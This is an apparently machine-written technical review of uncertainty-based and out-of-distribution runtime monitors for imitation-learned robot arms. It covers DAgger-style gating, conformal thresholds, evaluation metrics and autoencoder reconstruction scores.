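# Uncertainty-based runtime monitoring of robot manipulation policies learned from demonstrations

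## How robots learn from demonstrations and what a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor computes a number while a robot works and raises an alarm when that number passes a limit. The robots covered here are arms that handle objects, controlled by a policy, which is a neural network that copies human demonstrations. The network doesn't follow hand-written rules, so nobody can list in advance all the ways it will fail. Since 2016, researchers have looked for warning signs that a computer can detect while the robot works, chiefly the policy's uncertainty and how unusual the camera image is compared with earlier ones.

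In imitation learning, a robot learns a task by copying a person. The person steers the robot through the task many times while a computer records, at each moment, the sensor readings (the observation) and what the person made the robot do (the action). Training then fits a function, called the policy, to output the person's action when given the observation. For an arm that has to put a peg in a hole, the observation is an image from a wrist camera together with the arm's joint angles, and the action is a small movement of the hand. The training set might be a hundred recordings of a person picking up the peg, carrying it over and lowering it. One attempt at the task by the trained policy, from start to end, is called a rollout.

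Most current policies output a short sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk. In the usual arrangement, described by Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, the policy predicts a chunk from the last one or two camera frames. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk without taking in new images, and then the policy predicts again. The robot can go half a second to a second without new images, so a peg moving at five centimetres a second may travel five centimetres on one prediction. Many of these policies are also generative, meaning that they sample a chunk from a learned probability distribution, so the same image can yield different chunks. A diffusion policy, one widely used kind, starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps until a plausible chunk remains.

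Comparing raw images pixel by pixel is nearly useless because a slight shift of the camera changes pixel values throughout the image. Monitors that work from images therefore compress them first. The networks in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 16 by 16 cells with eight numbers each, or 2,048 numbers in all. These numbers are called a latent representation. If the compression works well, two views of the peg hovering over the hole have similar latent representations even though their pixels differ.

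### Why small errors grow

Suppose the policy brings the peg down two millimetres to the left of where any demonstrator held it. The training set has no image of the peg there and no example of how to correct its position. The policy has to extrapolate, and its next action may well move the peg further from the demonstrated positions.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the states the demonstrator visited can make up to T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. At each of the T steps there is a chance ε of a first mistake, after which all the remaining steps, at most T, can go wrong too. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, isolated mistakes would add up to 0.1 per rollout, while the bound allows 10. Some tasks reach this bound. Their remedy, DAgger (for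 "dataset aggregation"), runs the learned policy, asks the expert for the right action in the states the policy reaches, and adds those answers to the training data. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T, provided that an expert could recover quickly from any single mistake. An expert could quickly straighten a tilted peg, for example, but not retrieve one that has rolled under the table.

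Mistakes are hard to count when actions are continuous, because every movement differs from the demonstrator's by some fraction of a millimetre. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some tasks the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps disturbances by itself. Their proof uses two possible worlds with different physics and different experts, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which world the robot is in. A correction that steadies the arm in one world destabilizes it in the other. This is a worst-case result, and they also proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the exponential growth. In their simulations, diffusion policies drifted less than simple ones, and less still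 with action chunks.

How much drift matters seems to depend on the amount of data. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, Zeng and colleagues found that compounding errors strongly influenced policies trained on 100 demonstrations, but with 200 or more, another problem mattered more. People pause and realign during demonstrations, and a policy that receives only two frames has no information about how long a pause has lasted. It keeps repeating a good alignment motion until time runs out. Rounds of DAgger-style correction fixed missed insertions but not this endless realigning. A robot can thus fail in scenes that look just like its training data, where an alarm for unfamiliar scenes would not go off.

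### Unfamiliar, uncertain, failed, unsafe

While a robot is running, the state may be unfamiliar, the policy may be uncertain, the task may fail, or the situation may be physically unsafe. Each of these conditions can occur without the others, but work on robot monitoring often treats them as the same.

A robot can succeed even when its camera images are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data. For example, replacing the grey mat under a peg with a red one can make every image OOD without affecting how steadily the robot inserts the peg. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that recent policies often cope with brief or mild unfamiliarity, and *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) adds a second stage to its detector to discard harmless scene changes. In *Deployment-Time Reliability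 of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) tested a box-closing policy on boxes of unfamiliar size, where it still succeeded in 41% of rollouts. Three monitors that measured distance from familiar images, without such a stage, raised an alarm in every one of those successes.

Suppose the robot can grasp the peg equally well from the left or the right, and the demonstrations include both. The policy's sampled action chunks may then disagree even though any of them would work. On a simulated pushing task called Push-T, Agia found that the variance of the policy's output was a poor warning sign because it could be high in both successes and failures. Agia attributes this to the task having several valid ways of pushing. That explanation may be incomplete, because *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) estimated that Push-T demonstrations contain barely more than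 one mode of action. The same paper also describes a policy that fails with no spread in its output for a monitor to measure. The policy outputs a single average action, and on a task with two valid ways to grasp tissue, it reached between them and succeeded 0% of the time.

A robot can fail a task without doing anything dangerous. For example, it may hold a peg above the hole and keep realigning it until time runs out. In some of these failures, the policy switches erratically between motions, which an uncertainty score could detect. In others, it stalls or steadily puts the object in the wrong place. In Agia's tests, a score based on contradictions between successive action chunks caught only 44% of these steadier failures.

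Finally, the robot inserts the peg in a familiar scene with no sign of uncertainty, and on the way its elbow sweeps past a person's face. Three benchmarks from 2026 count cases like this in simulation, each with its own safety rules:

- *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports that 6–21% of the successful rollouts of each policy trained for its tasks broke a safety rule.
- *SafeManip* (2026) reports violations in 29–42% of all rollouts on one household suite, a persistent part of them in rollouts that succeeded.
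- In one comparison in *SafeStage* (2026), 33.68% of rollouts succeeded and only 10.11% succeeded safely.

The spread reflects the strictness of the rules more than the behavior of the robots. Still, failure and danger are somewhat related. In *SafeManip*, failed rollouts were about 1.7 to 7 times as likely as successful ones to break a rule each time a safety-relevant situation arose. A failure alarm therefore gives some protection against harm, but it misses harm done in rollouts that succeed. A low violation count can also be misleading. For policies not trained on the tasks, *MANIGUARD* traced between half and four-fifths of the apparent safety to rollouts in which the robot never engaged an object.

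*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, distinguishes scores that describe the behaviour, such as its success or safety, from scores that describe the policy, such as its uncertainty. Signals from inside the model are the easiest to obtain, but they are only indirectly related to the physical outcome. An uncertainty monitor can prevent harm only if uncertainty is associated with failure and failure is associated with harm.

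### Score, threshold and response

Every monitor has three parts: a score, a threshold and a response. The score is a function f that takes recent data, such as the last few images and actions, and gives a number at each step. The monitor raises an alarm when this number exceeds the threshold λ. The robot then responds by stopping, backing off, replanning or calling a person. For the peg, a simple score is the distance between the latent representation of the current image and the nearest one in the demonstrations. This distance measures how unfamiliar the image is, but testing whether it also predicts failure requires rollouts.

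Many scores instead aim to measure uncertainty, which the literature divides into two kinds. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes the usual meaning of each. Aleatoric uncertainty is dispersion in the data, and epistemic uncertainty depends on the information a model has. Uncertainty about whether to grasp the peg on the left or the right is aleatoric, because a thousand more demonstrations would still show both. A hexagonal peg that no demonstrator handled creates epistemic uncertainty, which demonstrations with hexagonal pegs would reduce. A monitor should normally react to the hexagonal peg and ignore the choice of side.

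*Fast Non-Parametric Heteroscedastic Imitation Learning With Geometric Priors* (2026) shows the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on a real robot. The model learned from three demonstrations of grasping a round bottle from different angles. It had high aleatoric uncertainty about the angle but low epistemic uncertainty, since the data covered that region. The controller let the arm yield in the direction where the demonstrations varied, so an operator could choose the angle.

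The division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is not clean. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that uncertainty from lack of knowledge and uncertainty that more training data would remove are not always the same. For example, if a camera cannot see the bottom of a hole, more pictures from that camera will never show whether the bottom is blocked, but one poke with a rod will. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that, in practice, many scores labeled "epistemic" are still mixed with aleatoric noise. Such a score can do well in a test merely by reacting to ambiguous inputs, without identifying anything that the training data lacked.

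### A threshold from ranks

An engineer could set λ by eye. Conformal prediction sets it by counting, and gives a bound on false alarms for any score whatever. Run the policy until it has succeeded N times and keep the highest score from each success. These N successful rollouts are the calibration set. Choose an error level α, the tolerable share of good rollouts with a false alarm. The threshold is then the k-th smallest of the N peaks, with

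k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Huang and colleagues use this rule for their surgical robot.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, derive the bound from ranks alone. Add one new successful rollout, which makes N + 1 peaks. If the new rollout is of the same kind as the old ones, its peak is equally likely to be the smallest, the second smallest and so on up to the largest, so each position has probability 1/(N + 1). The rollout sets off the alarm only if its peak lies above the k-th smallest of the old ones, and N + 1 − k positions satisfy that. The probability of a false alarm is (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1), which the choice of k keeps at or below α. (Ties can only lower it.)

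If N = 19 and α = 0.05, then k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. A new successful rollout exceeds it only if its peak is the highest of the 20, which has a 1 in 20 chance. A 5% level requires at least 19 successful rollouts. With 18, the formula still gives k = 19, but there is no nineteenth peak, so the threshold would have to be infinite and the alarm would never sound.

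The bound holds whatever the score measures. Even random scores would satisfy it, but a monitor using them would flag failed rollouts only about as often as good ones. The bound limits false alarms but doesn't limit missed failures. A guarantee on the miss rate requires examples of unsafe behaviour for calibration.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the N + 1 rollouts is equally likely. Independent rollouts under unchanging conditions meet this requirement, but it fails if the lighting changes after calibration or someone retrains the policy. Frames within a single rollout are not exchangeable, since the peg is over the hole late in the task and never at the start. Keeping only the peak score from each rollout avoids that problem. It also covers the whole rollout, because a rollout whose peak stays under the threshold never triggers an alarm. The drawback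 is that the threshold stays constant while normal scores rise and fall, so some later monitors let it vary with time. If either of two cameras can stop the robot, and each has a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, false alarms can occur in up to 10% of good rollouts.

The bound also holds on average over draws of the calibration set, whereas an engineer usually calibrates once. With 19 independent rollouts, the true false alarm rate exceeds 10% whenever all 19 peaks fall in the lowest 90% of the score's distribution, which has probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%. By the same calculation, the true rate exceeds the 5% bound in about 38% of calibrations. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the general result that, for independent data and continuous scores, the share of good rollouts left unflagged follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(N + 1) and α(N + 1), provided that (1 − α)(N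 + 1) is a whole number. In this example, the distribution is Beta(19, 1).

Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, observed the effect on images of colon tissue. With ten calibration examples and a target of 90% coverage (the share of cases without the bounded error), 19% of calibrations gave less than 85% coverage. The shortfall disappeared at 200 examples. An engineer who sets the threshold at the largest peak among successful rollouts needs 59 of them to be 95% sure that this threshold keeps false alarms under 5%.

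### Measuring a monitor

Agia's definitions are typical of the field. A true positive is a failed rollout in which the monitor raised an alarm at any step, and a true negative is a successful rollout in which it never did. The true positive rate is the share of failed rollouts that the monitor flagged, and the miss rate is the share it didn't flag. The true negative rate is the share of successful rollouts with no alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share with at least one.

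Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a monitor when most rollouts succeed. If 90 of 100 rollouts succeed, an alarm that never sounds is right 90% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, is 0.5, the same as a coin toss. Even a monitor with good rates can raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 rollouts, and the monitor catches 90% of failures with a 5% false alarm rate. It flags 45 failures and about 48 successes, so more than half of its alarms are false.

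AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, and chance is again 0.5. A monitor with a high AUROC can still perform badly if its threshold is poorly chosen.

These figures don't measure when an alarm sounds. An alarm after the peg has snapped still counts as a true positive, so papers also report detection time. Agia uses the time of the first alarm in a failed rollout. Huang and colleagues measure the delay from failure onset, when the rollout begins to go wrong, and report a mean of 0.98 seconds for the wrist camera on replayed recordings. A peg moving at five centimetres a second travels almost five centimetres in that time.

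## Policy uncertainty as a reason to call the human teacher, 2016–2021

In DAgger, an expert can correct the policy's mistakes only after the policy has reached the states where it makes them. At each step of training round i, Ross and colleagues gave control to the expert with probability βᵢ and to the partly trained policy otherwise. This probability shrinks from round to round, or drops to zero after the first, so the policy comes to choose most of the actions. They tested the method on a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy trained only on a person's laps kept falling off however many laps it had, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. Falls during training did no harm because the game put the kart back on the track each time.

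A real car or robot arm has no such reset, and a coin toss ignores danger. From 2016 on, several methods replaced the coin toss with a gate, a rule that uses the current state to choose whether the policy or the expert acts. Some gates need the expert's action at every step, so they can protect a robot only during training. Gates that need only the policy and its observation can also serve as runtime monitors.

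### Predicting the policy's error

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used a classifier instead of a coin toss to decide when the expert drives. In their method, SafeDAgger, a small network uses features the policy has already computed from the camera image to predict whether the policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a fixed limit. The limit was 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1 (a squared difference of 0.0025). With this limit, about a fifth of the initial training images counted as unsafe. When the classifier predicts a difference above the limit, the expert drives. Only those images, with the expert's steering, go into the next training set.

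The tests used a car-racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the expert. A policy trained on demonstrations alone drove perfectly when the classifier could hand control to the expert, which it did 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly by itself.

"Unsafe" here means only that the steering differs from the expert's. A difference of 0.05 hardly matters on an empty straight road but may cause a crash beside another car. In *DropoutDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) argued that a single limit on the difference is too strict far from danger and too loose close to it. They proposed measuring the policy's uncertainty as well.

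### The spread of predictions

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each pass. DropoutDAgger keeps it on while the policy runs. It feeds each observation through the policy N times, with different units off each time, and gets N slightly different actions. The policy may act only if at least a share p of these actions lies within a distance τ of the expert's action. In one experiment τ was 0.3 and p was 0.6. The policy fails this test if its actions cluster in the wrong place or scatter widely around the right one. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the expert and the policy together scored as well as the expert alone. Choosing between them by coin toss, or by a plain limit on the difference between their actions, lowered the score. Because the test needs the expert's action, it can't run on a robot that works alone.

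The same three researchers separated the two conditions a year later. In *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), the policy is an ensemble, meaning several networks trained on the same task. The policy may act only if its average action is close enough to the expert's (the discrepancy rule) and the networks agree closely enough with one another (the doubt rule). Suppose K networks propose the actions a₁ to a_K, with average ā. The variance is

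σ² = (1/K) · [(a₁ − ā)² + … + (a_K − ā)²].

Some later versions, such as *CubeDAgger* (2025), compare its square root, the standard deviation, with the threshold.

Five networks might each propose a speed for lowering a peg, in centimetres per second. For a familiar peg they propose 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, which average 2.0 with a variance of (0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.004. For a hexagonal peg that no demonstrator handled, they propose 2.0, 3.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0. The average is still 2.0, but the variance is (0 + 2.25 + 2.25 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.3. If the robot calls the teacher whenever the variance exceeds 0.1, it lowers the first peg itself and calls the teacher for the second. The networks disagree about the hexagonal peg because they started with different weights, and training pulls their answers together mainly where there is data.

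The doubt rule worked better than the discrepancy rule, the other half of the gate, which matters because the doubt rule doesn't need the expert's action. On a simulated pendulum, Menda and colleagues set both rules to let the policy act in the same number of states. The doubt rule permitted states close to the labelled ones, while the discrepancy rule permitted scattered states, many of them dangerous, where the policy and the expert agreed by chance. On HalfCheetah, training with the doubt rule produced a better policy than training with the discrepancy rule when both lowered the joint score by the same amount.

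The paper treats unfamiliar states as dangerous on the stated assumption that experts avoid danger, which makes dangerous states rare in the data. This assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the expert must pass close to danger to do the task. The paper also gives no method for choosing the thresholds.

### A threshold from human takeovers

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) sets its uncertainty threshold using human interventions. In this "human-gated" (HG) method, a person watches the policy drive a car, takes over when the car seems to be entering an unsafe state, and keeps control until it is safe again. Only these recoveries go into the training data. The method gives the person uninterrupted control partly because people steer worse when control switches randomly between them and the policy.

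At every takeover, the computer logs the policy's doubt. The policy is an ensemble that outputs a steering angle and a speed. If C is the covariance matrix of the ensemble's outputs, its diagonal holds one variance for each output, and the doubt is the length of that list treated as a vector:

d = ‖diag(C)‖₂.

HG-DAgger calculates doubt from the variances for steering and speed. If these are 0.03 and 0.04, the doubt is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Each takeover serves as a human safety label, and these labels are used to calibrate the score. The threshold is the average doubt over the last quarter of logged takeovers, so after 40 takeovers it is the average at the last ten. Kelly and colleagues considered earlier takeovers less relevant to the final policy because they happened under less trained policies. An older method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, set its threshold at three times the average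 distance between neighbouring points in the training data.

All the experiments were on driving, along a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart. In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the trained policy from random states with doubt above or below the threshold. From states below it, the policy collided 0.6 times and left the road 0.6 times per kilometre. From states above it, the policy collided 7.5 times and left the road 12.1 times per kilometre. The difference may partly reflect the choice of starting states. Starting positions ranged over twelve metres across a road six metres wide, so some were probably off the road, which a simpler test than doubt would have detected.

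A second test used a real car, a safety driver and simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road, while the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once. Kelly and colleagues call this evidence statistically limited. They also mapped doubt around the car for 40 random arrangements of obstacles. The learned threshold was close to the best one for separating free space from obstacles and off-road areas. In an example map, a moderately higher threshold marked dangerous areas as safe. They did not use the threshold to stop the car, leaving that to future work.

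The threshold is the mean doubt at the logged takeovers, so unless those values are skewed, about half of them fall below it. An alarm set at this threshold would have missed those takeovers, even though the person saw danger. The log also contains no safe moments, so the rule doesn't control false alarms. The threshold is sensible on average, but the rule doesn't bound either kind of error.

The threshold is also specific to one policy and one teacher. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a robot learning to wipe a whiteboard from a person who switched from straight strokes to a zigzag. In this task, EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger asked for less help than two competing methods because their scores had not been calibrated to the new behaviour. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) replaces policy uncertainty with a separate, fixed model's estimates of task progress to decide when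 to call the person, so the gate does not need recalibrating after every training round.

### Familiar but risky states

Policy uncertainty can miss task bottlenecks. For example, a ring jammed against the side of a peg may look much like the demonstrations even when the task is about to fail. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) shows a simulated driving episode in which an uncertainty-based gate gave no warning of a safety violation, then requested help while the car was driving correctly.

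*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added a risk score to the novelty score. Novelty is the variance of the ensemble's proposed actions, averaged over the action's components. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q is a network's estimate of the probability that the policy will still reach the goal, discounted so that later success counts for less. The robot calls a person when either score exceeds its threshold. It regains control when its proposed actions are close to the person's and the risk has fallen below the median risk of past states.

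The user chooses the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help, say 1%, and each threshold is set to the value that 1% of previously visited states exceeded. In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, with training starting from 30 demonstrations. Novelty triggered a call at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help | Human actions per training episode |
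|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24/100 | 17/20 | 19.8 |
| HG-DAgger | 57/100 | 20/20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49/100 | 18/20 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49/100 | 12/20 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73/100 | 20/20 | 43.6 |

Only the column for success with help is relevant to monitoring, because it reports attempts in which the gate operates after training has ended. Novelty contributed more than risk. The robot finished 12 of 20 attempts without the novelty criterion and 18 of 20 without the risk criterion. Part of ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger in success without help may come from extra teaching, since its policy received about twice as many human actions per episode. The gap was smaller on a physical surgical robot that threaded a cable around pegs, where ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and HG-DAgger in 10. Both methods reached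 15 of 15 with help.

The budget makes sense for a person who supervises several robots. Ten volunteers who each supervised three simulated arms completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 when they had to watch for trouble themselves. But the budget is an odd safety setting, because the threshold depends on how much help is available and would stay at the top 1% of scores even if a tenth of the states were dangerous.

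### Backing out of a failure

ThriftyDAgger still needs a person on call, whereas Hung, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective Visuomotor Control*, used policy uncertainty to make a robot arm retreat and try again by itself. They worked only in simulation, on three manipulation tasks with 4,000 demonstrations each.

The policy runs 50 times on each camera image with different units dropped out, and the arm executes the average action. The plain variance of these actions would be misleading because the arm slows down near an object, and small movements have a small spread. Hung and colleagues split each movement into its size and direction, weight the two, and add up the variances of the resulting four numbers. The uncertainty score is the sum of this total over the last 20 frames, or 0.8 seconds.

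To set the threshold, they took the highest score in each validation rollout and assumed that a rollout with a recovery would succeed at the policy's average rate. Suppose that rate is 50%, and that 20 rollouts exceed a candidate threshold, 4 of which succeeded without recovery. Recovery should then yield 10 successes instead of 4, a gain of 6. They chose the threshold with the largest gain. This method weighs lost successes against rescued failures, which is reasonable when a false alarm only wastes time and a missed failure harms nobody.

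After an alarm, the arm moves back to the least uncertain of its last 20 positions. A second network then predicts how uncertain the policy would be after each possible action, and the arm takes the action with the lowest prediction. The success rates over 100 test scenes, for the larger of two network designs, were:

| Policy | Push | Pick and place | Pick and reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 50% | 60% | 70% |
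| Dropout network, no recovery | 53% | 69% | 79% |
| Dropout network, random movement after an alarm | 60% | 74% | 82% |
| Dropout network, return to low uncertainty | 62% | 82% | 85% |

The paper's main gains of 12, 22 and 15 percentage points compare the last row with the first. Some of that improvement comes from the dropout network being a better policy. Recovery added 9, 13 and 6 points, and random movement achieved much of this. With standard errors of about four points, the smaller differences could be chance. All the recovery methods used the same alarm, and none started at random times, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from detecting trouble and how much from trying again. Some direct evidence supports detection, as success rates over 800 test rollouts fell as the highest score rose. In the pushing task, however, rollouts with middling scores succeeded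 about as often as the average.

The 50 passes also took about 0.1 seconds per step, compared with 0.03 seconds for the ordinary network. The simulated robot acted every 0.04 seconds, so a real robot acting at that rate would need a faster implementation.

### When several actions are right

All these spread-based scores use disagreement as a sign of missing data. This works when the expert mostly does one thing in any given state, a condition Menda and colleagues stated in EnsembleDAgger. Human demonstrators often don't, as with the peg that can be grasped from the left or the right. If five networks have learned both ways and propose sideways movements of +1, +1, −1, +1 and −1 centimetres, the variance is 0.96, far above the threshold of 0.1 that let the robot lower a familiar peg. Networks trained to minimize squared error, as in EnsembleDAgger, may instead all learn the average of left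 and right. The same error made the tissue-grasping policy fail with no spread to measure.

The first problem became more pressing once diffusion policies, which can learn both ways of doing a task, were widely used. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) demonstrated it with a point that must travel around a circle but can go in either direction. An ensemble's variance was high at the fork even though the training data covered it well. Predicting actions in chunks makes the problem worse, because two plans that start almost alike can end far apart.

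A score based on denoising error needs only one policy. The computer adds noise to the action chunk the policy has just generated and measures the policy's error in removing it. Chunks that resemble any of the demonstrations should give a low error, even if some demonstrations go left and others go right. The robot calls the expert when the error stays above a chosen quantile of the training errors for several steps in a row. On simulated stacking, pushing and plugging, with policies that succeeded about half the time, this score predicted failure better than the variance across five diffusion policies. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught, was 42.7% higher on average. Other later detectors still used the spread of sampled actions but measured it by entropy instead of variance.

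## Detecting unfamiliar scenes in compressed camera data, 2018–2024

A monitor can avoid the problem of several correct actions by checking the policy's input instead of its output. If the camera image resembles nothing in the demonstrations, the policy has to extrapolate, whether the peg has one good grasp or two. Raw pixels are a poor basis for measuring resemblance, and *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) notes that distances are often impractical to compute directly on such large inputs. Most methods therefore use latent representations, which are compressed versions of the images. The score can come from the error in rebuilding the image from its compressed version, the distance between that version and those of the training images, or a prediction of what will happen next.

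### Compressing and rebuilding an observation

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an observation x, made of n numbers, into a much shorter list z, and the decoder turns z back into an estimate x̂ of the original. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the reconstruction error over the demonstrations:

L = (1/n) · [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²].

Training requires no labels because the target is the input itself. Since z is short, the networks can't copy every pixel and have to use regularities in the data, such as the fixed shape of the gripper. If an image breaks these regularities, its reconstruction should be distorted. For example, an unfamiliar cup may be missing from the table. The monitor uses the reconstruction error as its score.

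*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent number. The decoder works from a random sample z of this distribution. Training maximizes

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder gives the original observation a high probability. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q departs from a chosen distribution p, typically a standard normal. It discourages the encoder from scattering its codes far apart. Training requires calculating how a small change in the encoder affects the result, which a random draw would normally prevent. The method therefore writes the sample as z = μ + σε, with ε drawn from a standard normal, so that training can still adjust μ and σ.

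### A robot that feeds people

Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017), in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, monitored a robot that brings food to a person's mouth. Their network received 17 signals: sound energy, three forces at the spoon handle, seven joint torques, and the three-dimensional positions of the spoon and the mouth. A camera located the mouth, but the network received no images. The encoder compressed the signals to three latent numbers. Both the encoder and the decoder used long short-term memory (LSTM), a network design that carries information from one time step to the next.

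For each signal j, the decoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The score is the negative log-probability of the real signals, which is, up to a constant, the sum over all signals of

(xⱼ − μⱼ)² / (2σⱼ²) + log σⱼ.

A deviation of 0.1 adds 2 through the squared term if σⱼ is 0.05, but only 0.125 if σⱼ is 0.2. Signals that normally vary more therefore need a larger deviation to trigger an alarm.

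Some stages of feeding are hard to reconstruct even when nothing is wrong, so Park and colleagues trained a second model to predict, from the latent state, the score to expect in a normal execution. They raise an alarm when the actual score exceeds this prediction by more than a constant. At the same false alarm rate, this moving threshold caught more anomalies than a fixed one.

The test used 352 feeding attempts with eight able-bodied people. Of these attempts, 160 included a staged anomaly, such as a collision between spoon and face, a loud noise or a frozen robot. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.871 on people it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.808 for an LSTM autoencoder without the variational part and 0.801 for a plain autoencoder. It reached 0.856 with four hand-designed signals instead of the 17. The choice of signals may not explain all of this small difference, because the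 17-signal version was also pre-trained on 1,203 extra normal attempts. Participants had learned the anomalies from demonstration videos, so the result may not carry over to real accidents.

### Reconstruction error in a simulated kitchen

Wong, Tung and colleagues (2021), in *Error-Aware Imitation Learning from Teleoperation Data for Mobile Manipulation*, used reconstruction of camera images to monitor a policy learned from demonstrations. A simulated wheeled robot had to fetch a bowl, empty it or put it away. In training, the encoder receives two observations taken H steps apart, and the decoder reconstructs the later one from the latent code and the earlier one. The future is unknown at runtime, so the detector uses the current observation as the later one and the observation from H steps ago as the earlier one. An ordinary-looking scene can therefore cause an alarm if it doesn't follow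 plausibly from the earlier observation.

Wong and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05 for every task after looking at a few expert rollouts. At the first alarm, the arm returns to a default pose. If the error stays high, or alarms recur a set number of times, the robot stops. Because the simulation could repeat a rollout exactly, they could rerun each one without the detector to see whether it would have failed. In the table below, precision is the share of flagged rollouts that would have failed, and recall is the true positive rate.

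| Task | Expert data: failures / precision / recall | Novice data: failures / precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear table to dishwasher | 66% / 96% / 100% | 83% / 93% / 77% |
| Clear table to sink | 49% / 97% / 87% | 99% / 98% / 66% |
| Set table from dresser | 37% / 100% / 86% | 92% / 98% / 59% |
| Set table from dishwasher | 49% / 88% / 100% | 48% / 90% / 95% |
| Dishwasher to dresser | 63% / 86% / 100% | 73% / 95% / 44% |

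Random alarms would have a precision equal to the share of rollouts that fail. With expert demonstrations, the detector's precision was much higher than that. With demonstrations from operators new to the system, precision was equally high, but in several tasks this was mainly because almost every rollout failed. Recall dropped as low as 44%. Wong and colleagues suggest that untidy demonstrations cover a wider range of states, so fewer failures look unusual.

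Returning to the default pose rescued few rollouts. With expert data, the detector changed success rates by at most 3.4 percentage points in either direction. Wong and colleagues also tested the policy's own uncertainty as a score, measured by the log-probability of its actions. This score had a precision of 48–85%, compared with 86–100% for reconstruction error. They tuned its threshold only briefly, on one task, which may explain part of the gap.

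### How a strange scene can pass as familiar

Reconstruction error reveals unfamiliar data only if the network rebuilds such data badly, and *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) showed that autoencoders can rebuild it well. Suppose all normal observations are pairs of equal numbers between 1 and 3, such as (1, 1) and (3, 3). An autoencoder with one latent number can store the average z of each pair and output (z, z). It then rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly, although that pair is far outside the range of the training data. Larger networks can do the same because many common designs behave like a linear function outside that range.

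Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched its latent space for unfamiliar images that it would reconstruct well. They found one that resembled none of these digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed real digit. Because they searched for such images deliberately, the result doesn't show how often they occur naturally. The defect appeared in only some training runs, and sometimes came and went between passes through the data. An engineer who has only normal data, with no examples of anomalies, can't tell whether a trained network has the defect.

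The distance from z to the nearest training code would flag (100, 100), since 100 is far from the range 1 to 3. But it would miss (0, 4), which has the same average as (2, 2). Reconstruction detects (0, 4) because the network returns (2, 2), giving an error of 4.

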